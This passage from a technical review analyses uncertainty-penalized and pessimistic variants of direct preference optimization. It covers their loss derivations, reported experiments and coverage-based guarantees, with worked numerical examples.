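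This penalty can still leave the policy worse than the reference. If the true rewards are 2.0 and 0.9, which the intervals allow, the average reward is 1.45 under the reference policy and 1.20 under the penalized policy. Measuring reward relative to the reference policy, as Fisch and colleagues do, would prevent this. The opponent would then lower the rewards of responses that the policy makes more likely and raise the rewards of those it makes less likely. Each unit of probability moved to the first response could reduce the average reward by 0.7, and each unit moved to the second could reduce it by 1.1, so the best choice would be to keep the reference policy.

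### Why the DPO loss adds the uncertainty

Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta u$ be the differences in reward and uncertainty between the two responses, and let $g$ be the policy's implicit reward gap. Only the distillation target has to change, from $\Delta r$ to $\Delta r - \Delta u$, so the loss becomes $(\Delta r - \Delta u - g)^2$. In the example, the target drops from 0.2 to −0.5.

DPO has no reward model to supply a target, so the penalty has to enter through the labels. Solving the formula for $\pi_u$ for the reward gives

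$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + u(x,y) + \beta \log Z_u(x).$$

Annotators judge responses by their reward, but the implicit reward now corresponds to the lowered reward. The loss must therefore add the uncertainty back before predicting the label:

$$-\log \sigma\big(g + u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big).$$

The plus sign makes the policy more cautious, even though it looks optimistic. A true gap of 0.2 means that annotators choose the first response 55% of the time. With labels in that proportion, the average loss is smallest when $g + 0.7 = 0.2$, so the policy's gap settles at −0.5, as in distillation. With a minus sign, it would settle at 0.9, and the policy would give the uncertain response 86% of the probability.

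With only one label per pair, the two methods are no longer equivalent. Distillation still has a finite target, but the penalized DPO loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, because adding a constant inside the sigmoid doesn't create a minimum. If the preferred response is the uncertain one, the initial weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the loss reaches its 99% confidence level at a gap of 3.9 instead of 4.6. If the rejected response is the uncertain one, the initial weight rises to 0.67. Liu and colleagues' LatentCP-DPO, by contrast, gives even a single decided pair a finite target.

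### Equal uncertainties cancel within a pair

The additive penalty depends only on the difference between the two uncertainties. If both are 0.8, the loss is plain DPO, even though little is known about either response. This is correct for the odds between the two responses, since lowering both rewards equally leaves those odds unchanged. But both should also lose probability to responses that are better understood. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a third response with an uncertainty of 0.1 should rise by a factor of about 4 relative to each of them. The DPO loss on the pair omits this effect because it contains no term for a third response. Zhai and colleagues avoided the problem by using reinforcement learning, in which each sampled response receives its own penalty.

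In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) derived the additive loss and tested it on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of about 161,000 pairs of conversations with an assistant. They trained five reward models based on GPT-2, each on a different 90% of the data, and used the standard deviation of the five scores as the measure of uncertainty. The policies used GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They tried penalties of about 10%, 30% and 50% of the average implicit reward.

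Besides the additive penalty, they tested a multiplicative penalty, which shrinks uncertain rewards, and a summed penalty, which puts $u(x,y_w) + u(x,y_l)$ into the loss. The table gives the average reward at the 30% setting, which was the best setting for each version over all 500 test prompts. The last column covers the 50 test prompts whose two responses in the dataset had the highest total uncertainty.

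| Source of the responses | 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive penalty | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Summed penalty | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Human-preferred responses in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |

The standard error of each policy's average over the 500 prompts is 0.011. The best additive setting leads DPO by only about 1.4 standard errors, while the multiplicative penalty leads it by more than 6. The other two additive settings scored slightly below DPO.

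Cancellation may fully explain the weak additive result. In an appendix, Houliston and colleagues convert each reward model's two scores for a pair into probabilities that sum to one. If one model gives the preferred response 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, the rejected response gets 0.4 and 0.3, so the spread is the same for both responses. The average standard deviations they report for preferred and rejected responses, both about 0.039, differ by less than one ten-billionth. If training used these converted scores, the additive penalty was zero, apart from rounding errors, on every pair. The scaling factor divides by the difference in uncertainty, so it would have magnified those errors.

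### Shrinking rewards instead of lowering them

The multiplicative version replaces $r$ with $r e^{-u/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly uncertainty shrinks the reward. This lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one toward zero, so an uncertain bad response gets a bonus. Preference labels determine only reward gaps, so the sign of a reward is arbitrary.

In the earlier example with $\tau = 1$, the shrunken rewards are 0.54 and 0.90, and the uncertain response gets 32%. Subtracting 2 from both original rewards changes them to −0.36 and −0.90 after shrinking. The uncertain response now gets 75%, more than the 60% it would get with no penalty.

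The derivation of the loss has a related problem. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = e^{u(x,y)/\tau}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_u(x)\right).$$

The constant $\beta \log Z_u(x)$ now has a different multiplier for each response, so it no longer cancels from the reward gap. With the original rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, the leftover term is 0.85, about four times the reward gap itself. Houliston and colleagues drop this term in the appendix on the grounds that $Z$ is often close to 1 in practice. They then train on

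$$-\log \sigma\big(e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}\, \hat r(x,y_w) - e^{u(x,y_l)/\tau}\, \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Adding the right constant to each prompt's rewards makes $Z_u$ exactly 1. But the shrunken rewards then average zero or less over the reference policy's responses. Unless they are all zero, some are negative and receive the bonus. In the example, the constant is −1.07, the rewards become 0.13 and −0.07, and the uncertain response gets 56%. No choice of $\tau$ could bring it below 50%, whereas the additive penalty brings it to 27%.

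The trained loss makes more sense as a way to limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. When $Z_u = 1$, a response with a reward of zero keeps its reference probability, so shrinking rewards toward zero keeps the policy closer to the reference. This caution is reasonable and resembles the interval worst case measured against the reference policy, although it does not give a lower bound on the reward.

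It is unclear whether this caution produced the higher scores. If both responses have the same uncertainty, the multiplicative loss is $-\log \sigma(e^{u/\tau} g)$, which is DPO with a larger $\beta$ for uncertain pairs. At the 30% setting the factor is about 1.3, equivalent to raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.78. The first updates on uncertain pairs are therefore larger than in DPO. DPO had barely improved on the starting model, so larger steps could account for part of the gain. However, the search for DPO's settings included $\beta = 1$, so a uniformly larger $\beta$ probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

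The scores are doubtful because the same five reward models used to estimate uncertainty also scored the results. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, they scored the multiplicative policy's answers well above the responses that people had preferred, and it is hard to believe that such a small model's answers were that much better.

In one example, a policy with the additive penalty was asked which herbs can cure cancer and listed supposed remedies that included "Lampshade". The reward models gave this reply an average score of 3.1, compared with 0.6 for the human-preferred reply, which warned against using herbs. The standard deviations of the scores were similar, at 0.27 and 0.25, so penalizing disagreement would not have caught the error.

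### Uncertainty from the graph of comparisons

Ensembles infer uncertainty from disagreement. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, instead calculate it from the number of comparisons that each response has taken part in. Their method, Robust DPO, draws a graph for each prompt in which the points are responses and the line between responses $i$ and $j$ has a weight $N_{ij}$, the number of times annotators compared them. The graph Laplacian $L$ is the matrix that satisfies

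$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} N_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

for any list of numbers $v$, one per response. If $v$ contains the errors in the estimated rewards, this sum is small only when frequently compared responses have nearly equal errors, which means that their reward gap is nearly right.

The coverage theorem assumes that the graph is connected, that the rewards sum to zero, and that each lies between $-B$ and $B$. It states that the errors of the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfy $v^\top L v \le R^2$ with probability $1 - \delta$, where

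$$R^2 = \frac{C}{\kappa^2}\left(A + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right), \qquad \kappa = \min_{|z| \le 2B} \sigma(z)\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big).$$

Here $A$ is the number of responses and $C$ is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The uncertainty of response $a$ is then

$$u(a) = R\,\sqrt{(L^\dagger)_{aa}},$$

where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$, a substitute for the inverse that $L$ lacks.

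For example, suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C four times. The uncertainties of A, B and C are 0.18, 0.17 and 0.33 times $R$. C rightly has the largest penalty, but A's is more than half as large despite the 100 comparisons, because the rewards are measured from the average of all three and C's reward is poorly known. The theorem limits the error in the gap between A and B to $0.10R$, while the separate intervals allow an error of $0.35R$, so turning the theorem into a penalty for each response discards much of what the comparisons established.

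The intervals can also be too wide to use. With $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the uncertainty of response C is 7.8, although the rewards span only 2. Reducing it to 1 would take about 60 times as many comparisons.

When a prompt has the usual two responses, their uncertainties are equal by symmetry, no matter how many annotators compared the responses, so the penalties cancel. Responses outside the data aren't connected to the graph, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The method suits problems in which a few options appear in many different combinations.

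Ahmed and colleagues first tested Robust DPO on a simulated grid in which an agent can take safe or risky actions and some actions appear in far more comparisons than others. They doubled the randomness of the environment for the test. Robust DPO had an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. They report no margins of error.

### Reweighting a trained policy

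The closed-form solutions with and without the penalty differ only by a factor for each response:

$$\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} = \frac{Z(x)}{Z_u(x)}\,e^{-u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ahmed and colleagues note that a developer can therefore add the penalty to a trained DPO policy without retraining it. In the example, the developer would multiply the first response's 60% by 0.20 and the second's 40% by 0.82, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. This gives the first response 27%, as before.

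For text, a developer could sample from the DPO policy and keep each response with probability $e^{-u/\beta}$. About 45% of samples would pass in the example. At $\beta = 0.1$, the uncertain response would pass only about once in 3,000 attempts. That rate is correct under the formula, but sampling could be very slow if most responses are uncertain. Reweighting also can't undo overfitting. If DPO has pushed the reward gap on a pair to 20, a difference in uncertainty of 0.7 lowers it only to 19.3.

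Ahmed and colleagues measured uncertainty differently in their language model test, in which they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Anthropic's preference data. They computed an ambiguity score from the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, then multiplied the policy's probabilities by a factor that falls as the score rises.

| Policy | Accuracy on preference pairs | Gap in log-probability |
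|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.58 | 21.97 |
| Reweighted, strength 1 | 0.58 | 22.20 |
| Reweighted, strength 3 | 0.58 | 23.05 |

The confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.48 to 0.67, which suggests the test used only about 100 pairs. Ahmed and colleagues present the wider gap, with accuracy unchanged, as support for the method.

However, the ambiguity score appears to be a single number for each prompt, and if so, reweighting can't change the policy. For example, halving probabilities of 60% and 40% gives 30% and 20%, and rescaling these to sum to 100% restores the original values. The average gap could still rise without any change in the policy if the calculation gave less weight to ambiguous pairs, which have small gaps.

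Even a real increase in the gap would not be evidence of pessimism, because DPO widens the gap when it overoptimizes. Ahmed and colleagues themselves interpret a shift toward smaller gaps in the grid experiment as a sign of pessimism.

### Anchors, reasoning scores and noise scales

A penalty that depends only on the prompt cancels in the DPO loss too, as Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, show in their derivation. Their method, UAPO, keeps the prompt-level term by splitting the loss in two:

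$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - a(x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(a(x) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A small trainable layer computes the anchor $a(x)$ from the prompt. Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty, but the loss doesn't tie it to uncertainty. For a given pair, the loss is lowest when the anchor is halfway between the two implicit rewards. The loss then becomes $-2\log\sigma(g/2)$, which is the DPO loss with half the $\beta$ and twice the weight.

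UAPO did not consistently outperform DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for answer length, UAPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO with Mistral-7B and 1.4 points higher with Gemma-2-9B, and the two methods tied with Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, UAPO scored 2.3 points lower than DPO with Mistral and 1.8 points lower with Llama, but 0.4 points higher with Gemma.

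Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, estimate uncertainty from the reasoning inside a response. Their method extracts the response's claims and the links between them as a graph. Uncertainty is high when repeated extractions give different graphs or when a separate checker is unsure whether the claims are correct. The loss is

$$-w \log \sigma\big(g + c\,(\Delta q - \lambda\,\Delta u)\big),$$

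where $q$ scores the content and structure of the reasoning, $c$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two terms, and the weight $w$ is smaller for uncertain pairs.

The difference in uncertainty has a minus sign here but a plus sign in the derivation above. With repeated labels, the best gap equals the true gap minus $c\,\Delta q$ plus $c\lambda\,\Delta u$, so the loss pushes the policy toward uncertain responses and away from well-reasoned ones. The weight $w$ is more conservative, but its only effect on a single pair is to slow training.

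TUR-DPO nevertheless improved on DPO in tests with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It solved 62.8% of problems on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, while DPO solved 58.7%, and its win rate on summaries was 64.8%, compared with 61.2% for DPO. When Abas and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, TUR-DPO's GSM8K score fell to 55.9% and DPO's fell to 47.6%.

Using the weights alone, with no reasoning score or uncertainty in the margin, gave 58.9% on GSM8K, almost the same as DPO. Removing only the weights gave 60.3%. Much of the gain therefore depends on the term with the unexpected sign. It may help by weakening the updates from pairs in which the preferred response already scores much higher, so that training concentrates on harder pairs.

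The most recent variant accounts for noise in the preference labels. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide the implicit reward gap by a scale $s(x)$ that is larger for prompts with noisier preferences. They train five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compute each pilot's gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. They caution that the scale may also reflect pilot errors that don't come from label noise.

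Without the other changes, the loss is $-\log\sigma(g/s)$, where $g$ is the gap and $s$ is the scale. If 55% of annotators prefer a response, raising the scale from 1 to 2 doubles the gap that minimizes the loss, from about 0.2 to 0.4. When the labels are very noisy, the response's true advantage must be larger than it appears from the labels alone. Widening the gap may therefore correct for noise, but it isn't pessimism.

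With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best version won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, counting ties as half, with a public reward model as judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These are the largest gains over DPO among the variants. But this version also uses annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was and divides each log ratio by the length of the response, so we can't tell from the comparison with DPO how much the noise scale contributed.

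The table applies each loss to the example, assuming that annotators choose the first, more uncertain response 55% of the time.

| Loss | Best gap | Probability of the uncertain response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 60% |
| Additive penalty | −0.50 | 27% |
| Multiplicative penalty, $\tau = 1$ | 0.12 | 56% |
| UAPO with the best anchor | 0.40 | 69% |
| Noise scale of 2 | 0.40 | 69% |
| TUR-DPO with $\Delta q = 0$ and $c = \lambda = 1$ | 0.90 | 86% |

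Only the additive and multiplicative penalties make the uncertain response less likely than DPO does. Only the additive penalty follows from a worst case over intervals, and it showed no clear gain in the test by Houliston and colleagues.

### Lower risk at the same average reward

A pessimistic method mainly aims to avoid bad outcomes, so average reward may not be the best way to evaluate it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how often training made a policy worse than the reference policy. They used PPO and multiplied the log ratio in the KL penalty by the variance $V(x,y)$ of the reward estimate, so the penalty is larger for moving toward a response whose reward is uncertain.

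They state that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/(\beta V))$, which divides the reward by its variance much as the multiplicative penalty shrinks it. But the proof divides by a variance that differs between responses as if it were a constant. The exact solution is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - m(x)}{\beta V(x,y)} - 1,$$

where $m(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As in the multiplicative loss, each response scales the prompt's constant differently, so it doesn't cancel.

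The experiments don't depend on this formula. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty, using ten scoring heads on a shared language model to estimate the reward and its variance. A separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the weighted version, not a significant difference. But 29% of the ordinary policies scored below the reference policy, compared with 5% of the weighted ones. In six further comparisons with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weighted version also had a lower risk and no significant difference in average reward.

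Part of the reduction could come from a stronger penalty overall. The log ratio has a weight of 1 in ordinary PPO, while the variance of the ten heads' scores averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses. Policies that stay closer to the reference tend to vary less even if the penalty ignores uncertainty. Comparing the weighted version with PPO at a uniformly higher KL weight would separate the effect of a stronger penalty from the effect of weighting it by uncertainty.

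## What the guarantees prove and assume

Several pessimistic methods come with a theorem that limits how far the trained policy's reward can fall below that of another policy, called the comparator. The strongest theorems require data only on responses the comparator would give. Weaker ones require data on every response any candidate policy might produce, which no preference dataset contains.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

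Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the preference data. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A policy's coverage coefficient is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$, averaged over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for a policy that matches the data and grows as the policy favors responses that are rare in the data. Single-policy coverage is the comparator's coefficient, and all-policy coverage, $C^{\max}$, is the largest coefficient of any candidate policy.

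Suppose three responses to a prompt make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data. A policy that always gives the first response has a coefficient of $1/0.50 = 2$. One that always gives the third has a coefficient of $1/0.01 = 100$, the highest possible. The coefficient roughly divides the sample size, since 1,000 sampled responses include the first response about 500 times but the third only about 10 times.

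If the third response is the best, the comparator's coefficient is 100, and a single-policy guarantee is no better than an all-policy one.

### How a lower bound removes the worst case

The earlier argument for choosing a single option by its lower bound also works for whole policies. Let $r^-$ be a lower bound on the true reward $r$ that is valid for every response, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average reward under $r^-$. Its loss relative to any comparator $\pi$ is at most the average of $e = r - r^-$ over the comparator's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

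$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{data}}}}\,\sqrt{\pi_{\text{data}}}\;e \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[e^2]}.$$

The loss therefore depends on the comparator's coverage and the average squared error on the data. Subtracting the same KL penalty from the average reward under $r$ and $r^-$ does not change the argument.

Without a valid lower bound, the loss can also include the amount by which the estimate overstates the reward of $\hat\pi$. The limit on that amount contains the coefficient of $\hat\pi$, which could be any candidate policy, so the guarantee needs all-policy coverage. In the example, suppose the true rewards are 0.6, 0 and 0, and the estimate is exact except that it gives the third response a reward of 1. The root-mean-square error in the data is only 0.1 because the third response is rare, but a policy that maximizes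 the estimated reward would choose that response and lose 0.6. With a valid lower bound that has the same root-mean-square error, the loss relative to always giving the first response would be at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1 \approx 0.14$.

Plain DPO has no such lower bound. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its guarantee with $C^{\max}$ and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, $R_{\max}$. The exponential factor comes from binary labels. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins only about once in 150 comparisons, so telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 takes many labels.

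Viano and colleagues also derive a bound for distilling a single reward model, which Fisch and colleagues did not provide. Distillation avoids the exponential factor because it learns from the sizes of the reward gaps, but its bound still contains $C^{\max}$. The proof assumes that the supplied gaps equal the true ones plus independent Gaussian noise. This might hold for a careful human rater, but a reward model's errors are usually systematic. If the reward model was trained on binary labels, its errors also reflect the limitations of those labels.

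### Why a KL penalty is not enough

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism. A policy's estimated average reward can exceed its true average by as much as $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square error in the data. For any $\beta > 0$,

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\epsilon \;\le\; \beta\, C^{\pi} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

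Subtracting $\beta C^{\pi}$ from the estimated reward therefore gives a lower bound for every policy at once, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If the reference policy produced the data, $C^{\pi}$ equals the chi-squared divergence from that policy, up to scaling and a constant. The KL divergence is at most $\log C^{\pi}$, so it grows far more slowly. In the example, always giving the third response instead of the first raises $C^{\pi}$ from 2 to 100 but the KL divergence only from 0.7 to 4.6.

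Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) uses the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences as its penalty. In the DPO loss, this replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logarithm is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can make a probability exactly zero, and the reward then can't be expressed through the policy. $\chi$PO also clips the implicit reward gaps to a fixed range.

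The table compares the two penalties in the example, using the flawed estimate and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | Share of data | True reward | Estimated reward | Best policy, KL penalty | Best policy, $\chi$PO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 47.7% | 93.7% |
| Second | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Third | 1% | 0 | 1.0 | 52.1% | 4.9% |

The KL-regularized policy has an average true reward of 0.29, slightly below the reference policy's 0.30, while the $\chi$PO penalty gives 0.56. A larger $\beta$ raises the KL-regularized policy's average, but no value brings it above 0.51.

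The difference comes from how far each penalty lets a response's probability rise. Under the $\chi$PO penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, compared with $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under KL. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

### The theorems compared

In the table, $N$ is the number of labeled pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of distinguishable rewards, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the numbers of possible prompts and responses. The bounds omit constants and minor factors.

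| Method | Limit on the loss | Main assumptions | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C^{\max}\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ | The optimal policy is a candidate | Only the pairs |
| Distillation of one reward | $\sqrt{C^{\max}(V+R_{\max}^2)\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ | Gaussian errors with variance $V$ | Reward gaps |
| Worst-case distillation (Fisch and colleagues) | An equivalence, with no rate | Pairs cover all responses; the family is convex | A family containing the true reward |
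| RPO (DPO plus a supervised loss) | $\big(e^{2R_{\max}}C^{\pi}\sqrt{\log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert} + \mathrm{KL}\big)/\sqrt{N}$ | The true reward is in a suitable class, such as a convex one | Samples from a well-covered baseline |
| $\chi$PO | $e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C^{\pi}\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ | The optimal policy is a candidate; implicit reward gaps are bounded | A reference policy that produced the data; $C^{\pi}$ to set $\beta$ |
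| PEPO | $\sqrt{C^{\pi}e^{R_{\max}}\lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^2/N}$ | A separate parameter for each prompt and response | Only the pairs |
| LatentCP-DPO | A sum that includes a lasting bias | Exchangeable pairs; correct preference model | Calibration labels and unlabeled pairs |

All the results except those for distillation assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model (LatentCP-DPO also allows its extension to rankings). If the developer sets $\beta$ without knowing $C^{\pi}$, the $\chi$PO bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi}$ instead of to its square root.

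Liu and colleagues measure coverage for RPO through reward errors. For each reward in the class, they divide the average error in the reward gap between the comparator's and the baseline's responses by the root-mean-square error in the reward gap in the data. Their coefficient is the largest of these ratios. When the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the squared coefficient is at most $C^{\pi}$ times the coefficient of the baseline.

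RPO's guarantee requires the convexity condition, while $\chi$PO's does not. Huang and colleagues show that without this condition, adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't ensure a single-policy guarantee. Their criticism also applies to p-DPO, whose worst-case family is convex only if training can reach every policy. The condition fails for real language models because a fixed-architecture network can't represent every average of the rewards it can represent individually.

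PEPO trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and gives each response the lowest of their implicit rewards, after centering. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proves that these rewards give a valid lower bound with high probability, which leads to a single-policy guarantee by the argument above. The lower bound concerns the gap between a response and the average response in the data, so arbitrary constants don't matter. The required number of policies is

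$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\log\frac{|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2}{\delta} \right\rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. This is about the number needed if each policy independently has a one-in-four chance of underestimating a given gap. A larger $L$ would leave less data for each policy, so the theory recommends the smallest number that ensures pessimism.

PEPO also has a bound that falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, with $\beta$ in the denominator. Faster rates are possible because the KL-regularized objective is curved around its maximum. A small reward error $e$ lowers the objective by about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, so the reduction scales with the square of the error.

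### How far the bounds reach language models

PEPO's theorem treats each full response as a separate option. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses, and the bound contains the square of that number. The formula for $L$, the number of policies, gives about 7,270 for a single prompt at $\delta = 0.05$, far more than a developer could reasonably train. A bound this loose puts no useful limit on PEPO's loss for a language model.

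The bounds for DPO, $\chi$PO and RPO depend on the number of possible policies or rewards rather than the number of responses. If each setting of a model's 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion. Counting only distinguishable policies would lower this figure, but nobody has shown that it would fall enough to make the bounds useful for datasets of ordinary size.

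The reward range adds to the problem. The full bound for RPO is

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\big(1+e^{R_{\max}}\big)^2\big(C_{\text{gap}}^2+1\big)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}},$$

where $C_{\text{gap}}$ is the coefficient based on reward errors and $\iota$ is the square root of the log of the number of distinguishable rewards divided by $\delta$. Let $R_{\max} = 5$, set both $C_{\text{gap}}$ and $\iota$ to 1, which is very generous, and ignore the KL term. Bringing the limit below 1 would still take about 750 million pairs.

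Even single-policy coverage may be poor for long responses. Jiang and Xie explain that probability ratios multiply across steps, so the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with length. If each token contributed a factor of 1.1 to the coverage coefficient, a response of 100 tokens would have a coefficient of about 13,800. With a factor of 1.01, it would be 2.7. The guarantees are therefore most relevant to comparators that differ very little from the data at each token.

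$\chi$PO's theorem also requires the reference policy to have produced the responses. This is false for popular datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. The PEPO paper makes a similar objection to RPO, but that objection seems too strong when the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses. Each preferred response is one of two draws from the data, so no response can be more than twice as common among the preferred responses as in the data. RPO's supervised loss needs only samples of the preferred responses, not their probabilities. However, RPO's theorem ignores sampling error because it treats the average over the baseline as exact.

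$\chi$PO may also be difficult to use in practice. Viano and colleagues found that adding a chi-squared term to their own methods could make training numerically unstable. A plausible cause is that $z$, the ratio of two whole-response probabilities, can become very large. A log ratio of 27, at the low end of the average values reported in *REBEL*, would make $z$ about 500 billion.

The bounds are worst-case limits, so these numbers don't mean that the methods fail. The bounds are mainly useful for identifying which kinds of error each method can withstand. A more basic problem is that every single-policy result assumes the method can represent the true reward. If it can't, the supposed lower bound can exceed the true reward. The loss can then include an overestimate of the reward for the trained policy's responses, which the data may not cover. The theorems also treat whatever reward generated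 the labels as the true one, so they offer no protection against a bias that all annotators share.

### The lasting bias of LatentCP-DPO

LatentCP-DPO uses calibration labels to find a set of plausible reward gaps for each new pair. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that the true gap falls outside this set with probability at most

$$m_{\text{gap}}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{m_{\text{label}}}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{gap}}$ and $m_{\text{label}}$ are the two chosen miss rates and $\Delta$ is the average distance between annotators' true choice probabilities and those of the assumed preference model. In their main experiment, the miss rates were 0.30 and 0.20. The true rewards could therefore lie outside the set for up to 30% of new prompts with a perfect preference model, and for up to 37.5% with $\Delta = 0.05$. This is weaker than a lower bound that holds for every response, so the earlier argument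 for single-policy coverage doesn't apply.

Their upper bound on the loss of KL-regularized reward is instead proportional to

$$\frac{C_{\text{comp}}}{\beta}\left(\text{misfit} + \Psi + \frac{d + \log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{opt}}}\right).$$

The misfit is the error of the best candidate policy, $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabeled examples. $\Psi$ reflects the uncertainty in the prediction sets and is at least $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon = m_{\text{label}}/m_{\text{gap}}$. In the main experiment, $\Psi$ was therefore at least 0.44, regardless of the amount of data.

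The coefficient $C_{\text{comp}}$ compares responses from the optimal policy with responses from each candidate policy and takes the worst case over all candidates. This makes it closer to all-policy coverage than to single-policy coverage, although it can be small in favorable problems.

The lower bound shows that part of the loss can be permanent. For some problems with pairwise labels, and for some outcomes of the pilot training, the loss is at least

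$$c\left[\frac{d}{n_{\text{opt}}} + (1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(m_{\text{label}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right)\right]$$

with probability at least 1/16. Here $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration labels, $\varepsilon$ is below one half, and $c$ depends only on $\beta$ and the range of the reward gaps. More unlabeled pairs shrink only the first term, and more calibration labels shrink only the last. With miss rates of 0.1 for labels and 0.5 for gaps, the bracket never falls below 0.036. A smaller $m_{\text{label}}$ can lower this floor, but it also enlarges the prediction sets and leaves more pairs undecided.

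The result rules out a general guarantee that enough unlabeled data will remove the bias caused by pessimism. Some problems may not have this bias, and the unspecified constant $c$ could make it negligible.

### A problem that pessimism cannot solve

Pessimism can also fail completely on a problem that another rule solves. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how to pick a good response from several sampled from a reference policy. Each response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the training data show which sampled responses were good. The paper's pessimistic rule uses every reward function that fits the training data and gives at least one of the current candidates a reward of 1. It scores each candidate by its lowest reward under any of these functions, then picks a candidate with a score of 1.

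The pessimistic rule works when the possible rewards are nested. Suppose the responses have a fixed order and all of them are good up to some unknown point that varies by prompt. At least one candidate is good, so the earliest candidate must be good, and the rule picks it.

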